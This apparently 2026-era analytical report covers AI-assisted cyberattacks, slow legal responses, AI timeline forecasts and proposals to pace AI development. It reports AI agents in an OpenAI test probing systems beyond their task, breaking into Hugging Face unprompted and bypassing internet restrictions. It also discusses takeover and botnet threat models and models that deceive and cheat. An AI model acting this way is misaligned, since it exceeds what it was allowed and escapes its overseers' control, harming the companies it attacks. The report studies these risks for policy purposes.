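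The success rate is weak evidence of what the agents can do, because victims are more likely to notice and report an attack that worked. The agency gives more useful advice on timing. It says these tools can often find and exploit a vulnerable system in a fraction of the time a person would take, which leaves companies much less time to react. It recommends that companies install critical updates for internet-facing systems within 24 hours, according to Inside IT's *Cyberangriffe mit KI*.

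A simple model shows why the time limit needs to shrink. Suppose that attackers try a given flaw on a given system at random moments, on average once every k days. If the owner patches after t days, the chance that an attacker gets there first is

1 − e^(−t/k).

| Average time between attempts | Patch after 30 days | Patch after 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 63% | 3% |
| 3 days | Almost 100% | 28% |

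The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. If AI makes attempts ten times as frequent, the owner has to patch ten times as fast to keep the risk the same. More frequent attacks can therefore make an old patching schedule dangerous even if no single attack is more sophisticated.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* quotes its view that the flaws are not new, but that attackers can now work faster and more persistently at low cost. Weaknesses that might have gone unnoticed for years can now be found within minutes, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*.

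The British agency says that the recent attacks mostly do not exploit known but unpatched flaws. It points instead to problems such as weak passwords, which have built up over years. The Swiss agency's list includes both. Installing every update within a day does not stop an attacker from guessing a weak password. An organisation that fixes its passwords does not need to match the attacker's speed, because someone who guesses a thousand times faster will still fail.

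Official help is also scarce compared with the number of likely victims. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) dealt with 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026 and gave support in 337 cases, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. In the same year, its automatic warning service alerted 8,500 organisations to suspected intrusions. Software can send ten times as many warnings at little extra cost, but the agency could hardly support ten times as many victims with the same staff. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, sees a real prospect of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months.

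### Laws that take years

New legislation is slower still. The EU AI Act's main safeguards for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before the deadline (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

| Step | Date | Time since the proposal |
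|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the AI Act | April 2021 | |
| Act enters into force | August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| First high-risk duties, original date | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| First high-risk duties, new date | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| Remaining high-risk duties, new date | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

The first postponement is 16 months. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, that is four doublings, a 16-fold increase:

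2^(16/4) = 2^4 = 16.

If a model could handle 16-hour tasks at the old deadline, its successor at the new one would handle 256-hour tasks (more than six working weeks), a 16-fold increase. The increase would be about 44-fold with a doubling time of 89 days, and about fivefold with a doubling time of seven months.

The horizons are measured on tests, so a 16-fold increase in them doesn't imply a 16-fold increase in danger. Legal duties to keep records or have a person oversee a system also still apply when the system improves. The calculation matters more for rules that name particular abilities or safeguards, because legislators would have to write those for systems several doublings ahead of the ones they know.

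Some of the delay is also a choice. The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, and it became law about eight months later. The EU can evidently change a major law that quickly when enough of its members want to, though postponing a duty is easier than agreeing on a new one.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of the most advanced AI models, in June 2025. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). That is about a year and a half from passage to effect for one state, not counting the time spent drafting the bill. Australia, where the Medicare breach strengthened the case for a dedicated AI safety law, expects to introduce one in 2027.

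In July 2026, a United Nations panel similarly concluded that policymakers are struggling to keep up with AI's development, according to *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* (Moon, 2026). The panel called for better safeguards and described AI as neither inherently good nor bad. *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (Massoud, 2026) reports that science is also falling behind AI. Faster legislation may therefore only produce bad rules sooner when researchers can't yet measure a risk well.

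### Faster responses

AI companies can act much faster than legislatures because they control the computers and can stop using them without anyone's consent. OpenAI blocked the hacking test on 20 July, the day it traced the attack. By 23 July it had shut down all known work using the same family of models, although it found one more version still running on 29 July. In a statement first published on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it was accepting slower research in return for stricter controls.

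Broader pauses followed at OpenAI and Anthropic. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). After an agent got around internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI stopped the affected run. By 25 September it had said it would pause other work in which its most capable models use tools, Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

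These pauses took days or weeks, which is good evidence against the idea that people can't respond to AI within months. But OpenAI's first shutdown came four weeks after the first alert, and only after its agents had broken into another company. Each company also decided for itself how much to stop and when to start again, so outsiders can't count on the same response next time.

Governments and companies can save more time by deciding how to respond before anything happens, as the Chicago exchange did. Since April 2025, Swiss operators of critical infrastructure have had to report certain cyberattacks within 24 hours, according to *Cross-border cyberthreats require international solutions*. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related incidents, which OpenAI has said it would welcome. By the time Australian officials were discussing the Medicare breach, OpenAI had given itself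 six business days to publicly disclose incidents that were ready to disclose and twelve for those that needed a minor investigation. If the longer limit had run from 12 August, it would have expired on 28 August, 13 days before the company emailed Services Australia.

In the Daily Maverick, Rosman advises preparing in the same spirit for slower changes. He wants South Africa to test its economic and social policies now against scenarios far more disruptive than its current plans for adopting AI. A government that has already worked out what it would do about mass unemployment will have less to decide later, even if the forecasts behind the exercise turn out to be wrong.

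Defenders can also use AI to notice problems sooner. OpenAI says the monitoring on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour in July as unsafe, but it had left those safeguards off to measure what the models could do. It is now using AI to search about 50 petabytes of records, more than any human team could read, for similar incidents. The search costs more than $500,000 a day, and OpenAI has notified over 100 organisations. But the search only finds incidents that have already happened, and someone at each organisation still has to read the message and act on it.

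If an automatic rule had required OpenAI's staff to stop any test whose agents probed systems outside their task, the alert of 27 June would have ended the run two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents might still have found the same route in a later test, and such a rule would also stop many harmless runs. A false alarm halts trading on an exchange for five seconds, but a laboratory could lose days of expensive computing, so it has a reason to leave the decision to whoever is on call.

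## How forecasters turn rates into dates

In November 2026 several forecasters moved major AI milestones into 2027. Other forecasts published that year put general AI at 2032, 2042 or 2050. Some of the difference comes from disagreement about how fast AI is improving, but much of it arises because forecasters are predicting different events.

### What the dates refer to

The AI Futures Project uses three milestones. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. A later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), arrives when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Top-Expert-Dominating AI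 (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work.

Surveys use other definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asks a panel of experts about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Jason Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026) gives the institute's definition as AI that beats experts in the top tenth at 90 per cent of non-physical work, for at most five times what a person costs. AI Impacts, a research group, asks AI researchers when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the latest answers.

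| Event | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI Futures Project | Probably in 2027 |
| All white-collar work (TED-AI) | AI Futures Project | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Every task, better and more cheaply | AI Impacts survey | 2042 (median) |
| AGI | Forecasting Research Institute panel | 2050 (median) |
| Every occupation | AI Impacts survey | 2098 (median) |

The dates in the two AI Impacts rows come from the same survey but are 56 years apart, more than twice the gap between the AI Futures Project's 2027 and the expert panel's 2050. One might expect them to be closer, since machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job as well. The researchers who ran the survey don't know why the difference is so large.

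A person could therefore expect an SAR in 2027 and still agree with the panel about 2050, if they thought AI would need decades longer to outdo experts at most other office work. Forecasters can also appear to agree when they don't. The last of nine predictions in this year's *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, is "AGI 2027". Lee points out that the report doesn't define AGI, so it is unclear how to score the prediction a year from now.

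Forecasts of danger involve more events. Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes the arrival of a capable system from its effects on the physical world, the point after which people can no longer change the outcome, and a visible takeover. He expects an SAR to lead quickly to the other abilities, because a company could use it to build better AI. That prediction could be wrong even if the date for the SAR is right.

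A quoted date may be the forecaster's most likely year rather than the median, the year by which they give the event a 50 per cent chance of happening. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a member of the scenario's team explains that Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028 when the scenario was published in April 2025. The team kept the story in 2027 because he still thought that was the most likely year. Other members had later medians, and the writer suggests reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case.

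The two kinds of date differ because projects can run late by much more than they can finish early. Suppose a project has three stages, and each most often takes four months but averages eight because some go badly wrong. A scenario in which every stage takes its most likely time lasts one year, but the average project takes two.

### From a doubled pace to a Superhuman AI Researcher

The AI Futures Project published its November update five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR's central estimates are that the pace of progress has doubled and that AI caused about 80 per cent of the increase, which implies that progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. The AI Futures Project calls this a 1.7-times AI-attributable acceleration and says it puts reality five months ahead of *AI 2027* on that measure.

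To turn a rate of progress into a date, a forecaster also needs to estimate how far away the milestone is and whether the rate will change. The update tries several assumptions about both.

| Method | Date for an SAR |
|---|---|
| Research taste keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Staff estimates of their own uplift keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's automation levels follow their recent trend | Late 2027 |
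| Each extra ECI point keeps adding more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match a 1.7-times acceleration | February 2027 |

Research taste is skill at choosing what to investigate and which experiments to run. The first method projects recent improvement in this skill forward in a straight line, without assuming that AI will speed up progress any further. Of the two dates, only the later one accounts for uncertainty about the model's parameters.

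The second method starts from employees' reports of their own productivity. Lifland and colleagues note that these reports may be too high, but that an exponential curve may rise too slowly because it leaves out the extra speed that automation would bring.

The third method's result depends on the shape of the curve. A straight line through Anthropic's figures for the share of work Claude leads, under 1 per cent in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August, reaches 100 per cent in about February 2028. An S-shaped curve through the same figures, starting at 1 per cent in February 2026, passes 95 per cent around March 2027. Neither calculation is the group's own. Leading a task under human supervision is also a lower standard than replacing the world's best researchers.

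The fourth method gives a date of December 2027 if the staff estimates of uplift are accurate. It gives July 2027 if AI provided no meaningful automation a year ago, which would mean that all the acceleration has happened since. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion.

The agreement of six methods on roughly the same 18 months is weaker evidence for a date than it looks, because most of them rely on data from Anthropic and several use the same estimates of acceleration or uplift. If Anthropic's employees overrate their productivity or METR has misjudged the share due to AI, several of the dates will be too early for the same reason.

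### Dating an Automated Coder from uplift

In August the group published a simpler calculation that shows how much the inputs matter. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that the benefit of AI to programmers grows exponentially. They define the benefit as the speedup minus one, because a speedup of 1 means that AI isn't helping at all. If programmers now work U times as fast and an Automated Coder corresponds to a speedup of V, the waiting time is

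log₂((V − 1)/(U − 1)) × doubling time.

Kokotajlo's median inputs were a current speedup of 2, a speedup of 20 for an Automated Coder and a doubling time of five months. The benefit, which is the speedup minus 1, therefore had to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months at five months each, which gives a date of May 2028.

Kokotajlo's inputs were compromises between conflicting evidence. METR's updated trial of programmers found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's staff survey in April gave an average speedup of 4 times. The surveys implied a doubling time of about two months, or 3.5 months after a correction for an unusually strong new model. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because colleagues he respected thought growth was slower. The table uses his value of 20 for an Automated Coder and varies the other two inputs.

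| Coding speedup in August 2026 | Benefit doubles every 3.5 months | Benefit doubles every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | July 2028 | May 2029 |
| 2 | November 2027 | May 2028 |
| 4 | May 2027 | September 2027 |

The dates span two years, and every input has some support. So forecasters who fully agree on the method can still disagree about whether the milestone is months or years away.

The group previously forecast the Automated Coder's arrival from METR's time horizons. It grew dissatisfied with that method because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasting from uplift avoids this problem and part of Naam's objection to extending test horizons to real work. But it replaces a measured test result with a number that staff mostly estimate for themselves.

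In August, estimates based on horizons, uplift and company revenue gave similar dates, but the forecasters' overall forecasts for an Automated Coder still covered a very wide range.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

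All three saw a real chance that the milestone would arrive within the next year. But Lifland also saw a one in ten chance that it would arrive after 2070, which is hard to tell from a headline that gives only his median.

### Filtering out the slow futures

The AI Futures Model is a larger simulation that includes the feedback from AI's help with research. It runs many possible futures, each with different assumptions about things like how quickly research taste improves. For the November update, the group kept only the futures in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026. In half of these, an SAR arrives by February 2027.

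That is earlier than the straight-line method's dates because, in the model, automation can increase the pace further and AI usually starts with better research taste. In the median surviving future, AI already matched a median human researcher in September 2026. When the group also required the acceleration in May to have been only 1.2, the dates moved later, because those futures usually had slower growth.

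Before METR's report, the chance of an acceleration of at least 1.7 by November was less than 4 per cent even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one. Filtering treats that acceleration as certain. A forecaster who trusted the old model would first ask how reliable METR's estimate was.

With a prior chance of 4 per cent, the odds against such an acceleration are 24 to 1. For the odds to become even, METR's evidence would have to be 24 times as likely if the acceleration were real as it would be otherwise. If it were only ten times as likely, the chance would rise to

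(0.04 × 10) / (0.04 × 10 + 0.96) ≈ 29 per cent.

A large surprise gives the forecasters good reason to doubt the old model. They looked for errors in its parameters and structure but reached no strong conclusions about which were to blame. The February 2027 date is weak because it comes from a model they think went wrong somewhere. The straight-line method doesn't depend on the whole simulation, so its dates of July or September are easier to defend.

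The group's final forecast, which also draws on its members' judgement, is that an SAR will probably arrive in 2027. Lifland's median had previously been about 2030, according to Mowshowitz, and Kokotajlo had given a 50 per cent chance before 2029. Mowshowitz thinks an SAR in 2027 is somewhat less than 50 per cent likely. Unless there is an effort to slow down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

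The forecast assumes that no one deliberately slows AI development substantially. Suppose an SAR has a 60 per cent chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody slows down, and there is a one in four chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent that. The overall chance is then 0.75 × 0.6, or 45 per cent. Several companies paused some of their work in 2026, so this assumption could easily affect the result. The forecasters want a pause, and if they got one, a missed date would not show that their forecast was wrong.

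### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano gave a timeline for a different event, an AI takeover, in the Hinton Lectures, which he delivered in Toronto in November. On the first evening, he said there was a high risk of a takeover within three years, and "meaningful risk even in the next six to 12 months". By a takeover, he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He added that much of the risk is further in the future. The next evening, he put the nearer period at six to 18 months, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

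He told the audience that he had no quantitative model of a takeover and no set of similar past events, so any number would be a subjective opinion. He thinks building AI in the fastest and easiest way would carry about a 50 per cent risk, but he expects people to be more careful than that.

In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). If no such loss occurs in the first year, his estimates imply a risk of about 6 per cent in each of the next two. "Meaningful" and "high" could have meant risks of this size to him at the time, but by November he had become more worried.

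On the Dwarkesh Podcast that month, he gave a much larger number for a different event. The host summarised his view as a one in three chance that within a year, without a slowdown, companies could have superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. That figure, reported in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), is about how powerful AI might become, and a takeover would also require such a system to attempt one and succeed.

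Part of Christiano's case is that AI has begun to do paid work it couldn't do a year ago. He cited a test by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, that uses freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. AI completed fewer than 2 per cent of them acceptably a year ago and now completes about 40 per cent. The result matters for the dispute over real work because these jobs are closer to what customers pay for than most benchmark tasks. But, as with other percentage scores, the jump may overstate how much ability rose.

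He also compared AI research with mathematics, where he thinks AI produced more progress in October than people had in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier and needs more computing, but said companies are investing far more in automating it. The difference in computing matters because a mathematician can check a proof without running an experiment, while a new training method may need weeks on expensive chips before its value is clear. October's results are good evidence that AI can advance a whole field quickly, but weaker evidence about how quickly it can advance one that has to wait for experiments.

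Christiano said that within two months he had raised his estimate of the probability that AI progress will keep accelerating from 50 per cent to about two-thirds, based on data that gave him low confidence. He complained that companies hold the most important information.

Christiano's record gives some reason to take the change seriously. He helped to invent the training method behind modern chatbots and led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. In a 2023 interview, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel described Christiano's timelines as relatively modest, at 15 per cent by 2030 and 40 per cent by 2040. A warning from someone who used to expect slower progress is more informative than one from someone who has always predicted imminent disaster. But his record and earlier forecasts don't show that the evidence supports a takeover within months, and they don't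 make up for the data that companies withhold.

The people raising the alarm are also not independent of one another. Mother Jones notes that Christiano and Cotra, who argued that AI is dramatically speeding up AI research, are married. Both cite METR's assessment, as does the AI Futures Project. Three forecasts based on one assessment are much weaker evidence than three separate assessments would be.

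### Hinton's reaction

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, introduced Christiano at the lectures. Two days later, Hinton said he had been telling people that AI might become smarter than humans within ten years, but Christiano was saying that "this stuff might happen in the next 18 months." Hinton added, "And that's terrifying." Digi24's *„Nașul AI” îi va avertiza pe liderii UE* relays the remark from The Telegraph, and Freedom Bunker's *That’s Terrifying* (2026) gives the English wording. Hinton said he would pass the warning on to European leaders at a summit in Dublin that Friday.

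Hinton was repeating Christiano's estimate, so his remark doesn't count as a second forecast of 18 months. It does show that a leading scientist found Christiano's argument persuasive enough to repeat to heads of government. Hinton also combined two different claims, his own ten-year estimate for machines becoming smarter than people and Christiano's estimate of the risk of takeover. Christiano had said that much of that risk lay further in the future.

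The press made the claim even stronger. Digi24's article opens by stating that superintelligent AI will take control of the world within three years and kill people unless someone stops it. Christiano had spoken of a risk, and said it was reasonably likely that many people would die if a takeover happened.

Narayanan and Kapoor have long objected to giving governments numbers for this kind of risk. Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that people trust published probabilities because most come from a tested method, but those for AI catastrophe do not. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, so he doesn't object to forecasting in general. Christiano accepts the main premise when he calls any such number a subjective opinion. The lack of a tested method makes his 4 per cent unreliable, but it is equally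 a reason to distrust a confident claim that the risk is zero.

### Expert panels, surveys and prediction sites

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AGI much later. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree by 2100 that AGI exists. An expert who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80 per cent, or 40 per cent.

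The panel's demanding definition also makes the date later. An AI company could automate its own research long before anyone built a system that met the definition in law, medicine and accountancy. Panel members answered between 20 April and 11 May, six months before METR's assessment, and some may have changed their minds since.

AI Impacts' survey is larger but older. Researchers answered the fourth edition in December 2024, and the group published it in September 2026. Portfolio gives each edition's median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people.

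| Edition | Median date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The expected date moved by only two years between 2016 and 2022, then moved 17 years closer over the next two years. A reader in 2022 who took 2059 as the field's settled view would have been badly misled about what the field would say soon afterwards.

The survey invited researchers who had published at six leading venues, and about 10 per cent responded. The authors think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. These researchers see unreleased models, but they also have reasons to believe in their employer's plans, so it isn't clear which way this skews the result.

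In July 2026, the median forecasts on Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast events, were August 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI system and October 2032 for the first general one. Each question had more than 1,700 forecasters. To qualify, the general system must have abilities that have little to do with automating research, including assembling a complicated model car with a robot. The median forecast for that system moved later, from about 2031 at the end of 2024, even though models were improving rapidly.

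### Company targets

OpenAI has published the clearest company dates. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a February 2026 essay, described OpenAI's plan for hundreds of thousands of automated research "interns" within about nine months and a fully automated workforce in about two years. OpenAI said in September that it had reached the intern goal. Its target date for an automated AI researcher is March 2028.

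A target differs from a forecast because the company that sets it can influence the outcome. The company can assign more staff and chips to the goal, or announce that a system qualifies even if outsiders would have set a stricter test. OpenAI chose both the intern goal and the measurements it used to judge success. Its announcement that it had succeeded is therefore better evidence that it is keeping to its plan than that it will meet the next goal on time.

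OpenAI's target falls between the other forecasts, later than the AI Futures Project's expected year for an SAR and far earlier than the expert panel's date for AGI. But OpenAI could meet it with a system that does useful research on its own, even if that system couldn't replace the best human researchers as an SAR could.

### How *AI 2027* has done so far

*AI 2027* made enough precise predictions for its authors to compare them with events. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They raised the estimate to about 75 per cent in July and gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent in August.

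| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The coding time horizon was either slightly ahead of the scenario or well behind it, depending on the baseline. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the group's original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the group's published graph, which contained an error.

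The scenario, published in April 2025, places the rise from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 per cent of that pace, the rise would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, 32 to 51 months after publication. At 75 per cent, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. In February, the authors chose a later range, from mid-2028 to mid-2030, because they expected hiring and computing growth to slow.

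An average grade can hide the measure that matters most. Second Thoughts objected that benchmark scores and data-centre construction had raised the average, while AI's help with software research was only 17 per cent of the predicted level by the authors' own estimate. That help drives the scenario's intelligence explosion. The authors answered that company revenue, which reflects how useful customers find AI, had since overtaken the prediction.

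In February, AI's help with research was one of the measures furthest behind the *AI 2027* scenario, but by November METR judged that the resulting acceleration was five months ahead of it. This apparent reversal may reflect real progress during 2026, but it also shows how poorly anyone could measure AI's contribution at the start of the year.

### Dates that moved both ways

Kokotajlo's own forecasts have moved later as well as earlier.

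| When he made the forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |

The later dates followed a new model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had, largely because the group assumed less help from AI before that point. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, based on a Guardian report, said in January that the group now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034. Kokotajlo's personal median for coding was somewhat earlier.

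By April he had brought it forward again, partly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than he had assumed. He had also thought an Automated Coder would need an 80 per cent time horizon of three years, but the performance of Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded him that one year would be enough. Dividing the requirement by three removes 1.6 doublings. At his estimate of four months per doubling, about six months of the change came from this new judgement about the target rather than from new measurements of progress.

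Revising dates both earlier and later is a good sign in a forecaster. If the revisions always went the same way, other people could predict the next one and should adopt it in advance. But Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved about two years earlier between January and August 2026, and a revision that large means his dates are much less precise than a named month suggests.

A forecast can also be far off even when most of its inputs are right. Cotra's 2020 forecast, known as "bio anchors", estimated when companies could afford a training run comparable in computation to a human brain's development. According to a review quoted in a comment on the LessWrong version of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the forecast came close on how much companies would spend and how much computing the money would buy. But it assumed, largely on the basis of one paper, that algorithms would improve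 by 30 per cent a year, when the real rate was about 200 per cent. Over ten years, 30 per cent a year compounds to a 14-fold improvement, and 200 per cent to about 59,000-fold.

### Who has been too slow and who has been too fast

Forecasters outside the AI companies have more often underestimated AI progress than overestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Only company leaders were generally too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd, who argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, concludes that he also underestimated how fast AI would progress.

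The Forecasting Research Institute also said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its panel was substantially underestimating progress. But experts have sometimes overestimated it. In a survey about 2025, participants predicted a year-end score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, and the best model reached 81 per cent. The same participants underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

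It is unclear how far these records apply to dates decades away. A 2015 study cited in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* found that superforecasters could tell what would and wouldn't happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. The panel's date of 2050 is nearly 30 times as far away. A forecast for 2027 is closer to the range where researchers have measured such skill, but it concerns a kind of event that has never happened.

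Company leaders' forecasting records look worse when a prediction has to come true by its stated date. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September and found only one correct, the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses include Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

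The ledger is made up of the loudest predictions, so it isn't a fair sample. It also counts a forecast as a miss if the event happens six months late, whereas Todd would call that forecast slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what company leaders expect in six months tends to happen in six to 18. In September, OpenAI restated its goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which was 18 months away. Todd's scoring can't establish whether the same ratio holds over that longer period, but if it does, OpenAI would reach its goal between March 2028 and March 2031.

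## Whether short timelines justify urgent action

Governments and companies have to decide when to start preparing before they know which of these forecasts is right. People who call for urgency argue that if preparation takes longer than the time that may be left, it has to begin before the evidence is conclusive. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello while an army cuts down his forest.

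### A response that takes 16 months

A simple model can put rough numbers on the argument. It assumes that the milestone, if it hasn't arrived yet, is equally likely to arrive in any given month. If the median date is m months away, the chance that the milestone arrives within t months is

1 − 2^(−t/m).

Suppose a response takes 16 months, slightly less than New York's AI safety law needed to get from passage to effect. With a median of 12 months, the chance that the milestone comes first is about 60 per cent. With a median of 24 years, like the expert panel's date of 2050, it is about 4 per cent. Someone who gives the short view a weight of only 20 per cent gets

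(0.2 × 0.60) + (0.8 × 0.04) ≈ 15 per cent.

Four-fifths of that 15 per cent comes from a view this person thinks is probably wrong.

The numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. The panel's date of 2050 and most talk of 12 months refer to different events. Assuming the same chance every month is also unrealistic, because on the short view it gives the milestone a 6 per cent chance of arriving in the first month.

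The 15 per cent is the chance that a response begun today will finish too late. The benefit of starting today is how much a delay would increase the chance of finishing too late.

| Length of response | Start now | Start in 6 months | Start in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 15% | 19% | 21% |
| 4 months | 5% | 11% | 15% |

Waiting a year to begin a 16-month response adds about six percentage points to the risk of being late. Shortening the response from 16 months to four lowers that risk by ten points. A government that learned to respond in four months could wait a year and be no worse off than one that began a 16-month response today.

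Waiting is also a slow way to learn whether the short view is right. If a year passes without the milestone, the probability assigned to that view falls only from 20 to about 11 per cent. New measurements could change it much faster, as METR's did for several forecasters.

The model leaves out how bad the milestone would be, what the response costs and whether it works. Preparation that doesn't work is worth nothing, however short the timeline. Suppose an unprepared world has a one in ten chance of disaster when the milestone arrives, and preparation halves it. Starting now instead of in a year then lowers the chance of disaster by 0.06 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.3 percentage points. That is worth up to 0.3 per cent of the disaster's cost, which is $900 million if the cost is $300 billion, and far more if the disaster might kill everyone.

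### Amodei's case for an extra year or two

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models, for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

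This danger requires only agents that behave like the ones in July but are better at hacking, not a Superhuman AI Researcher. A person could therefore reject every forecast of superintelligence in 2027 and still take the danger seriously.

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying that year's models to learn how to control powerful ones would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computer networks, so researchers can now examine those behaviours directly. He believes that spending "an extra year or two" on alignment before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

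Anthropic has since tried this on a small scale by delaying the start of its next model's main training run by at least six weeks, to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*, the delay helped the company move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. This is good evidence that a company can use extra time, but weaker evidence that a year would be enough for alignment, a research problem with no list of known faults to work through.

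In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation based on the idea. The most specific proposal is a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic will wait 14 days as an experiment.

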